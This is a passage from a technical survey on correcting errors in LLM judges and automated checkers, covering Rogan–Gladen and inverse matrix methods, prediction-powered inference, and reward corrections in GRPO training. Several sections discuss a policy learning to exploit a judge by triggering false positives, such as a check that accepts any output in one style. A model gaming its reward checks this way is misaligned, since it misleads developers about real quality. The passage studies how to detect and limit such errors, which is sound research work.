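Rubrics may still be worth using despite these failures. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues argue for dividing an instruction into separate checks. They based their checklists on the ways candidate responses failed, which should reduce omissions. They also combined the judge's scores with scores from checking programs, which can prevent some wrong verdicts.

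*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found benefits from the ordinary weighted sum, which raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. When the study used a common set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained writing policy in at least 98% of the comparisons they decided. The paper does not establish why writing improved, though it suggests that the policy may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

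Rubrics also worked well for filtering training data. The same study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a published set of responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and the HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1. Selection strength may not be the only difference in this comparison, because another model may have written the responses. Still, the result shows that training on data chosen with a rubric can improve the same qualities that reinforcement learning against a weighted sum made worse.

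## Matrix correction of measured success rates

When a policy's pass rate rises, part of the rise may come from better outputs and part from more bad outputs passing. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If they know the test's TPR and FPR, they can calculate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. A developer can use the same calculation to estimate how many of a policy's outputs are good. The calculation corrects only the overall rate and can't identify which outputs are good, so correcting the reward for each output in training is a separate problem.

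### Inverting the misclassification matrix

The error rates of one check in the running example form a 2×2 *misclassification matrix*. Each column gives the probabilities of a pass and a fail for one kind of output:

| | Truly good | Truly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Check fails | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Multiplying this matrix by the true shares, 0.2 good and 0.8 bad, gives the observed shares:

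- passes = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34
- fails = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66

The *matrix method* runs this calculation backwards, multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix:

- good = ((1 − FPR) × passes − FPR × fails) / J
- bad = (TPR × fails − (1 − TPR) × passes) / J

Passes and fails add up to 1, so the first line simplifies. Writing s for the pass rate, the share of good outputs is

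π = (s − FPR) / J = (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.20.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and statisticians call it the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. The estimator fails when J is zero, because the pass rate then does not depend on π.

Without the correction, the example check's pass rate is too high when fewer than two thirds of outputs are good and too low when more are. If a policy improves from 20% good outputs to 80%, its pass rate rises only from 34% to 76%.

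In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the same test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. With a TPR of 0.941 and an FPR of 0.031, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure.

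Comparing groups requires a larger table, such as one that counts ill and healthy people among those exposed and not exposed to a drug. In 1977, Barron gave a matrix formula for 2×2 tables, assuming that the error rates were the same in both groups. Greenland and Kleinbaum (1983), in *Correcting misclassification two way tables and matched pair studies*, extended it to larger tables, matched pairs and groups with different error rates. If one check grades two policies with the same error rates for both, the FPR cancels out, and the true difference in accuracy is the difference in pass rates divided by J. If the check's error rates differ between the policies, each policy needs its own matrix.

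### The inverse matrix method

In 1990, Marshall proposed working from predictive values instead. The *inverse matrix method* takes the PPV and the share of good outputs among those that failed, and weights them by how many outputs passed and failed. In the running example, these shares are 0.53 and 20/660 = 0.03, so

π = 0.34 × 0.53 + 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.20.

Nothing is divided by J, and the estimate can't fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

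*Matrix Methods for Estimating Odds Ratios with Misclassified Exposure Data* (1999), by Morrissey and Spiegelman, compares the matrix and inverse matrix methods with maximum likelihood, the most efficient way to use the data. When error rates differ between the groups, the inverse matrix method is always more efficient than the matrix method. In a study of sudden infant death and antibiotics in pregnancy, the inverse matrix method had a relative efficiency of 0.99, compared with 0.19 for the matrix method, so the matrix method's estimate had about five times the variance. When the groups share error rates, either method can be more efficient.

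In *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) analysed data from the same infant-death study, with boys and girls in separate tables, and found a much smaller gap. When they allowed error rates to differ, the variance was 0.051 with the matrix method and 0.040 with the inverse matrix method.

The two methods also need different samples of labelled outputs. Suppose a developer labels 100 outputs that passed the example check and 100 that failed. This sample gives the right predictive values, but it contains too many passes, so the apparent TPR is 0.95 and the apparent FPR is 0.33. With these rates, the matrix method would estimate that 2% of outputs are good instead of 20%. Greenland and Kleinbaum warned more generally that a study's design can make its error rates differ from those in the population.

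### Variance and impossible estimates

Dividing by J magnifies random variation as well as the signal. Suppose a developer scores n outputs and estimates the TPR from m₁ labelled good outputs and the FPR from m₀ labelled bad ones. The variance of the matrix estimate is then approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J².

Halving J therefore roughly quadruples the variance. In the running example, trusted labels for all 1,000 outputs would give the true success rate with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. With the check's verdicts and exactly known error rates, the margin is 4.2 points. If the developer must estimate the error rates from a separate random sample of 200 labelled outputs, of which 40 are good and 160 bad, the margin grows to 8.7 points.

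The HIV estimate of 2.4% is even less certain, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of its variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. The corrected prevalence would be 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

Estimates fall below 0 or above 1 when the pass rate lies outside the range between the FPR and the TPR. This can happen by chance in small samples, but Edwards and colleagues point out that it can also mean the error rates don't apply to the population under study. A developer who replaces a negative estimate with zero may miss this problem.

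### When the error rates have changed

Wrong error rates can also produce a plausible corrected rate. In the earlier case where the true success rate stays at 0.20 while the FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the pass rate climbs to 0.58. A developer who still uses the original FPR gets a corrected rate of (0.58 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.54 and concludes that the policy's success rate has nearly tripled. The correction increases the false improvement from 24 points in the raw pass rate to 34 points in the corrected rate.

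The developer cannot detect the problem from the confidence interval. If they score 1,000 outputs and believe the error rates are exact, the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.59. Scoring more outputs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

The table applies both methods, using the starting error rates and predictive values throughout:

| What happened | True share good | Pass rate | Matrix method | Inverse matrix method |
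|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The policy improved and the error rates stayed the same | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The FPR rose to 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| The developer kept only outputs that passed | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

A real improvement and a rise in the FPR lead to similar pass rates and similar matrix estimates, so the verdicts alone can't distinguish them. The matrix method is right when the TPR and FPR stay fixed, as they do when errors are random. The inverse matrix method is right when the predictive values stay fixed. Selecting outputs by their verdicts keeps them fixed, because it changes the number of passing outputs but not the fraction of those that are good. The last row assumes that the check would give each output the same verdict again. Training a neural network can change the TPR, FPR and predictive values all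 at once, and then neither method is safe with old labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error in the matrix estimate. If ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the current rates minus the ones the developer uses, and J comes from the rates the developer uses, the bias is

(π × ΔTPR + (1 − π) × ΔFPR) / J.

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.34, which accounts for the whole apparent improvement. By the same formula, a change in the FPR matters most while good outputs are rare, and a change in the TPR once they are common. If the policy learns a format that the check never wrongly rejects, the TPR rises from 0.9 to 1, which adds 3 percentage points to the estimate when 20% of outputs are good and 11 when 80% are.

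Fiedler tested what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and a judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
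|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Matrix method, Qwen's error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Matrix method, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty, but the estimate was useless because the correction divides by the judge's J, which was 0.09 on Gemma's answers.

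Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, but a similar J isn't enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the corrected comparison showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Two stages of one training run are also different models, and if the policy is learning to exploit the judge, there is more reason to expect their error rates to differ than there was in this comparison.

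### Joint matrices for several checks

With two checks on two distinct requirements, an output has four possible true states and four possible patterns of verdicts. If the errors are conditionally independent, the probability of each pattern is a product of one entry from each check's own matrix. For example, if an output meets only the first requirement, the chance that it passes only the first check is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For two checks from the running example, the joint matrix is

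| | Meets both | Meets only the first | Meets only the second | Meets neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Passes only the first | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Passes only the second | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Fails both | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Mathematicians call this arrangement the *Kronecker product* of the two matrices. To build it, replace each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so the share of outputs that meet both requirements is

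(0.8² × passes both − 0.8 × 0.2 × passes exactly one + 0.2² × fails both) / 0.7².

If the true shares in the four columns are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, then 32.7% of outputs pass both checks, 44.6% pass exactly one and 22.7% fail both. The formula recovers 0.30 from these figures. It divides by J once for each check, so weak checks quickly make it unstable. With two checks that each have a J of 0.3, it divides by 0.09. The matrix also grows fast, and ten checks would need 1,024 rows and columns.

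A developer could instead treat the composite as a single check and measure its own TPR and FPR. For redundant checks, this is simpler and doesn't require independent errors. But the FPR of a composite of distinct checks changes with the share of near misses. In the earlier example with three requirements, it rose from 0.051 to 0.149 as the policy improved. Correcting the final pass rate with the old FPR gives an accuracy of 77%, while the joint matrix gives the true figure of 73% because the error rates of the three components did not change.

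The joint matrix is this simple only if the two checks' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 on outputs that meet neither requirement, those outputs pass both checks 12% of the time instead of 4%. The formula that assumes independence then estimates that 35% of outputs meet both requirements, although the true share is still 30% and the error rates for each check are exactly right.

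Correcting for dependent errors requires estimating the joint matrix. *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this when a study may misclassify both exposure and disease. Barron's version has four error rates, a TPR and an FPR for each variable. The general version has twelve, because each of the matrix's four columns contains three free probabilities. To estimate them, researchers need both true values and both imperfect measurements for each person in a random subsample of the study's own participants.

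Tang and colleagues fitted three error models to data on two vaginal infections from a study of women with or at risk of HIV. Only the most general model, with dependent errors and error rates that differ between groups, was adequate. They see the matrix formulas mainly as a way to understand the problem and recommend maximum likelihood for estimation.

### Corrected evaluations by model judges

Researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language-model judges in 2025 and 2026. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the error rates. In a simulation of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labelled outputs, the usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected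 interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a tenth of the comparisons, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

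A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those 200 outputs that are good. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If the TPR equals the specificity and judge verdicts are unlimited, the matrix method can have lower variance than the human labels alone only when J is above 0.71. At a J of 0.9, it has lower variance for any true accuracy between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

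*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the true success rate on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the pass rate on the full set. In the running example, the difference is 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the success rate among the labelled outputs and adjusts it by

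λ × (pass rate on the full set − pass rate on the labelled outputs),

where λ depends on how informative the judge is. For the example check, the best λ is about 0.5 when verdicts are unlimited. If 18% of the labelled outputs are good and 32% of them pass, compared with 34% of the full set, the estimate is 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.19. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

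Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance. For pass/fail verdicts, their own most efficient estimator works out to be the inverse matrix method, because it replaces each verdict with the share of good outputs among labelled outputs that received the same verdict. With 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited verdicts from the example check, the 95% margins are

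| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matrix method (Rogan–Gladen) | ±7.6 |
| PPI | ±5.6 |
| The 200 labels without the check | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ or the inverse matrix method | ±4.5 |

Even a check with a J of 0.7 therefore makes the estimate worse with the matrix method, whereas with PPI++ it improves the estimate about as much as 100 extra labels would.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. They used a tenth of the votes (41 to 49) as labels, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen estimator and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But the labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak did not narrow the intervals.

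PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's experiment. Using the same labels as the matrix method with separate error rates, it estimated a difference of −0.7 points in mathematics, close to the true +0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.2 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval (9.0 to 19.5).

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it can reuse labels from a set with a different share of good outputs. In their simulation, half of the evaluated outputs were good, while the share in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased because the judge's TPR and FPR were the same in both sets, but PPI and the inverse matrix method were biased. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the evaluated outputs. Fiedler shows that if the labelled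 outputs come from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

For a policy in training, the matrix method's main advantage is therefore that it can reuse old labels, but this is safe only if optimization hasn't changed the TPR or FPR. Checking that requires new labels on the current policy's outputs. If those outputs are a random sample, PPI++ can use the same labels to estimate the success rate more precisely.

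## Correcting the reward itself

The inversion behind the matrix method can also replace the reward for each output with a number that is right on average. If r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the *backward correction* uses the reward

(r − FPR) / J.

For one check in the running example, a pass becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A good output passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A bad output's average is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, although no single output receives exactly 0 or 1.

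The idea comes from supervised learning with mislabelled data. Natarajan and colleagues developed it for two classes in 2013, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extended it to any number of classes by multiplying the training loss by the inverse of the misclassification matrix. Wang, Liu and Li applied it to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018). They prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still converges to the best policy with corrected rewards, and their upper bound on the samples needed grows with 1/J². They report that the correction raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

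In a game, even a constant error in the reward can distort what the policy learns. If every step earns a spurious 0.2 points, the policy can collect more reward by prolonging the game. A language model that gets one verdict per answer cannot do this, so results from games may not apply to it.

### When the correction cancels out

For a single check with the same error rates everywhere, the correction subtracts one constant and divides by another. If J is above zero, the ranking of outputs stays the same, so best-of-n and rejection sampling choose the same outputs. GRPO cancels the correction entirely, because subtracting the group's mean removes the first constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the second. In the earlier group with three passes out of eight, the advantages stay at +1.29 and −0.77.

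Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This is equivalent to keeping the raw verdicts, multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and multiplying the KL penalty by J. For the example check, the learning rate would rise by 43% and the penalty would fall by 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues show that wrong estimates of the error rates also change only the scale, as long as the estimated J is positive. The correction therefore has a limited effect, and poor estimates are unlikely to do serious harm.

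To make the correction affect advantages in standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also change the divisor. They subtract the variance that the check's errors add, to estimate how much the rewards would vary if every verdict were right. At the start of the running example, this lowers the divisor from 0.68, the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, to 0.40. The average gap in advantage between good and bad outputs rises from 1.48 to 2.5, its value with a perfect check.

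Small groups make that estimate unreliable. El Mansouri and colleagues sampled five answers per question. With the example's error rates, a lone pass among five answers would have an advantage of 4.0 instead of 2.0, even though nearly half of all passes are bad at that stage. In groups with two to four passes, advantages would rise by only 15% to 27%.

The correction can change the ranking if error rates differ between outputs. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer, and accepts every correct decimal but only half of the correct fractions. If the correction uses a separate error rate for each format, an accepted fraction earns 2 points and an accepted decimal earns 1. Correct answers then average 1 point in either format, so the policy no longer loses reward by writing fractions. A developer who knew the checker's error rate for each format could probably repair the checker instead.

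Scores with more than two levels are another exception. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that errors between several reward levels can change which policy is best. Suppose a judge gives wrong answers 0 points. It gives partly right answers 2 points in 60% of cases and 1 point otherwise, and fully right answers 2 points in 70% of cases and 0 otherwise. Partly right answers average 1.6 points and fully right ones 1.4, so training favours the worse answers. Inverting the 3×3 matrix of these rates restores the averages to 1 and 2, but the corrected reward for a score of 1 is −1.8, lower than the reward of 0 for a score of 0. A score of 2 becomes 2.9.

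### Restoring the weights of a rubric

In a weighted sum, each criterion has its own J, so the correction doesn't cancel. As with Fan and colleagues' reward gain, criterion k counts on average with weight wₖ × Jₖ. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for safety and 1 for style, and the judge has a J of 0.3 on safety (TPR 0.6, FPR 0.3) and 0.9 on style (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05). Safety then counts 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and style 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which reverses the intended order:

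| Average reward | Safe but badly written | Unsafe but well written |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw verdicts | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Corrected verdicts | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The correction restores the order by scaling up the safety verdict. A pass on safety now adds 4.67 points and a fail subtracts 2, which makes the noise in this criterion 3.3 times as large. The safe response leads by 1 point on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is 4.5 points. If the errors are independent, it takes about 80 such pairs for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

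In this example, the correction doesn't change the outcome of any single comparison. With or without it, a response marked as passing safety and failing style outscores one marked the opposite way, so the four possible results stay in the same order. The unsafe response still wins 54% of comparisons and the safe one 42%. Best-of-2 would therefore choose exactly as before, but training can benefit because it also uses the size of each reward. In other rubrics, the correction does change individual rankings, and the noise it adds can make them worse, as probably happened when Fan and colleagues equalized the gains.

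The least reliable verdicts may well be on the criteria that matter most. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that judges find subjective qualities such as tone and helpfulness harder to assess reliably than format or length. One response is to give unreliable criteria less weight, the opposite of what the correction does. This reduces noise, but in the example it would give safety even less influence.

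*RAR^2* (2026) measures reliability by separating stable differences between responses from noise in judging the same response. This method would miss a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Wang and colleagues suggest blending raw and corrected rewards, accepting some bias to reduce noise. This works poorly when the raw rewards favor the worse response. In the safety example, an equal blend gives the safe response an average lead of 0.35 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. Blending reduces the noise but shrinks the lead proportionally more, so establishing the lead takes about 280 pairs instead of 80.

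A better judge raises J without magnifying the noise. When Fan and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B with the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly rose from 75.3% to 84.9%, and from 14.9% to 37.0% on a harder rubric set. They also trained a small network to choose the weights that best reproduced the true order of responses. These weights improved the rankings in nine of ten settings and lowered the share ranked entirely correctly by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth. Learned weights can balance a criterion's importance against the noise in its verdicts, which dividing by J doesn't do.

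### Requirements that must all hold

If a good output must meet every requirement, the true reward is the product of the true verdicts, so a developer might multiply the corrected verdicts. With two checks from the running example, an output that passes both gets 1.14 × 1.14 = 1.31. Passing only one gives −0.33, and failing both gives 0.08, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. These are the same coefficients the joint matrix gave for estimating success rates.

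Whether the product is right on average depends on how the errors are related. For outputs in a given true state, let c be the covariance between the two raw verdicts. Dividing each verdict by its J divides the covariance by both, so

average of the product = true reward + c / (J₁ × J₂).

The second term is zero if the errors are conditionally independent, and the product is then unbiased. The table compares this case with errors that have a correlation of 0.5:

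| Requirements met | Raw, independent | Raw, correlated | Product, independent | Product, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

When the checks' errors are correlated, the corrected reward ranks outputs that meet neither requirement above near misses, while the raw all-must-pass rule still ranks them correctly. The correction makes the reward worse even though it uses the exact error rates of both checks.

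Weak checks make the problem worse. If both checks have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3, the formula divides the covariance by 0.09. With the same correlation, an output that meets neither requirement gets 1.17 points on average, more than the 1 point intended for an output that meets both. A weighted sum avoids this because correlation between the checks doesn't affect its average.

Multiplying the verdicts of weak checks produces a lot of noise, even when their errors are independent. With three such checks, an output that passes all of them earns 2.33³ = 12.7 points, and the reward for a good output averages 1 with a standard deviation of 7.

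Rubric verdicts are often not independent of one another. Yazdani and colleagues tested whether verdicts on pairs of criteria remained dependent after accounting for each response's estimated quality. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share that remained dependent was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

A developer could avoid the product by correcting the all-must-pass verdict as one check, using its own TPR and FPR. But this correction again only shifts and stretches the reward, and the composite's FPR changes with the share of near misses.

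### The forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the backward correction to GRPO and adds a *forward correction*. The names come from supervised learning, where a forward correction multiplies the model's predictions by the misclassification matrix instead of inverting the matrix (*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Cai and colleagues' forward correction reweights each output's contribution to the update and needs only the false negative rate (FNR), which is one minus the TPR.

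Suppose a positive weight makes an output more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. Giving each pass a weight of FNR and each fail a weight of FNR − 1 has the required effect. For the example check, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9:

- good outputs: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0
- bad outputs: 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7

On average, the update leaves good outputs alone and pushes bad ones down with strength J. The update does not divide by J, so the weights stay between −1 and 1 however weak the check is. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward correction was more stable than the backward one under heavy noise.

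These weights are again the raw verdict minus a constant, here the TPR. Adding a constant to every weight has no effect on average, because raising every output in proportion to its probability leaves the policy unchanged. So if errors are random, the raw verdicts and both corrections move the policy in the same direction on average. They differ in step size and in how much each update varies. Gupta and Joshi explain that Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO's normalization because subtracting the group's mean would otherwise remove the forward correction's constant.

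The constant does change how the algorithm treats rejected answers. A fail has a weight of −0.9 at an FNR of 0.1, but only −0.4 at an FNR of 0.6. A checker that rejects most correct answers provides little evidence against the answers it rejects, so the algorithm suppresses them less.

### Results with corrected rewards

Cai and colleagues' largest reported gain came from a checker that rejected correct answers in certain formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also hurt performance outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

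The format result is encouraging because the errors were systematic, whereas the theory assumes random ones. The weaker push against rejected answers may explain the result. But the errors were false negatives, which a policy can avoid by changing its format, so the result provides little evidence about false positives.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with Dr. GRPO in 16 settings with artificial flips. Accuracy rose in all of them, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. They then used real reward models as checks and estimated their error rates from labelled examples, half of which they had deliberately corrupted:

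| Policy and task | Reward model | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

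Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. But each run used one pair of error rates for all questions, so the correction only multiplied the advantages by 1/J. Training on raw verdicts with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty should work equally well. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so its results don't show that knowing the error rates gave the policy better information.

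In a shorter test, the correction added 2.2 to 7.7 points with ordinary clipping or none. With very tight clipping, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.1. This would make sense if the benefit came largely from bigger steps, which tight clipping prevents.

Three experiments with standard GRPO and Qwen3-0.6B give an idea of how much the results vary by chance:

| Source of the verdicts | Raw | Corrected rewards, usual divisor | Corrected rewards and divisor |
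|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flips, J = 0.7 | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The paper's argument implies that the first two columns should be the same, because GRPO cancels the correction when it uses the usual divisor. But they differ by 3.7 points in the second row, and El Mansouri and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the divisor needs correcting too. Random variation between runs or an implementation detail is a more likely cause, and either could also explain the gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points in the last column.

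Some corrected runs beat training on clean rewards. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% at a J of 0.7, compared with 65.7% on clean rewards. The correction can at best restore the clean signal on average, so something else must have helped. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Wang and colleagues, who saw the same effect in some games, suspect that the extra noise encourages exploration.

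### Errors the correction can't remove

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems where half of the answer keys were wrong answers generated by the model itself. They supplied the true noise rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. Neither the correction nor any of four other modified algorithms improved on plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

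The correction did no better against the human mistakes in BIRD. Models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected data, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points for plain GRPO. On GPT-OSS-120B, the correction made the result considerably worse.

One pair of error rates can't describe such data, because J is negative on questions whose key matches the model's own mistake. If the average J is positive, a correction based on that average still leaves the update pointing the wrong way on those questions. Correcting each question separately would require knowing which keys are wrong, and a developer who knew that could fix or remove those keys instead.

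Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. The algebra suggests that neither would work. In the earlier example, where the check accepts everything written in one style, the FPR is 0.12 and J is 0.88. The backward correction gives a pass 1 point and a fail −0.14, so bad outputs in that style still get the top reward. Updating the error rates as the policy changes doesn't help either. If the FPR rises to 0.9, a fail gets −9 points, but a pass still gets 1.

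A developer who had found the style could measure the error rates on it separately. But J is zero for outputs in that style, so the verdicts on them contain no information about quality, and correcting the reward cannot add any.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training only on rejections that the developer can trust, which doesn't require error rates. With an FNR of zero, the forward correction does something similar, because passes get a weight of 0 and fails a weight of −1. This stops the algorithm from directly rewarding false positives, but the probability taken from rejected outputs moves to other outputs, which can include false positives. If each output's probability changes separately, the style example still ends at 67% accuracy, as it did with the raw verdicts.

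Another option is to skip doubtful updates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit-First VAPO* that clipping and similar limits can shrink an update that points the wrong way but can't reverse it. Dividing by a positive J can't reverse it either. Their method either accepts each update, sends it to a second verifier, or drops it, and uses trusted labels to bound the share of accepted updates that point the wrong way.

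With Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K, the method accepted 41% of the proposed updates. About 7.0% of the accepted updates pointed the wrong way, against a target of at most 8%. That share was 2.6 percentage points lower than when the researchers selected the same number of updates at random, so most of the low error rate came from the verifier, not the selection. The bound held in 57 of 60 runs with several kinds of noise, including correlated errors between verifiers. It applies only to the outputs and verifiers tested, so a change in either requires a new bound based on new trusted labels.

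## Validation substudies during optimization

Most of the corrections above need error rates, and rates measured earlier can become wrong as a policy trains. Epidemiologists estimate such rates with a *validation substudy*. They choose a subsample, obtain both the imperfect measurement and a trusted one for each person in it, and count the disagreements. For a developer, the trusted measurement might be an expert's review of a program. Reviews are expensive, so the developer has to decide which outputs to review and how often to repeat the substudy.

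### Choosing the outputs to label

A substudy is *internal* if it labels some of the outputs that the check is currently scoring, and *external* if it takes error rates from other outputs, such as those in a published benchmark of judges. External rates are valid only if they are *transportable*, meaning the check errs in the same way on both sets of outputs. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains why nutrition researchers rarely trust external rates for dietary questionnaires. Different groups eat different foods, so many studies calibrate the questionnaire on a subsample of their own participants.

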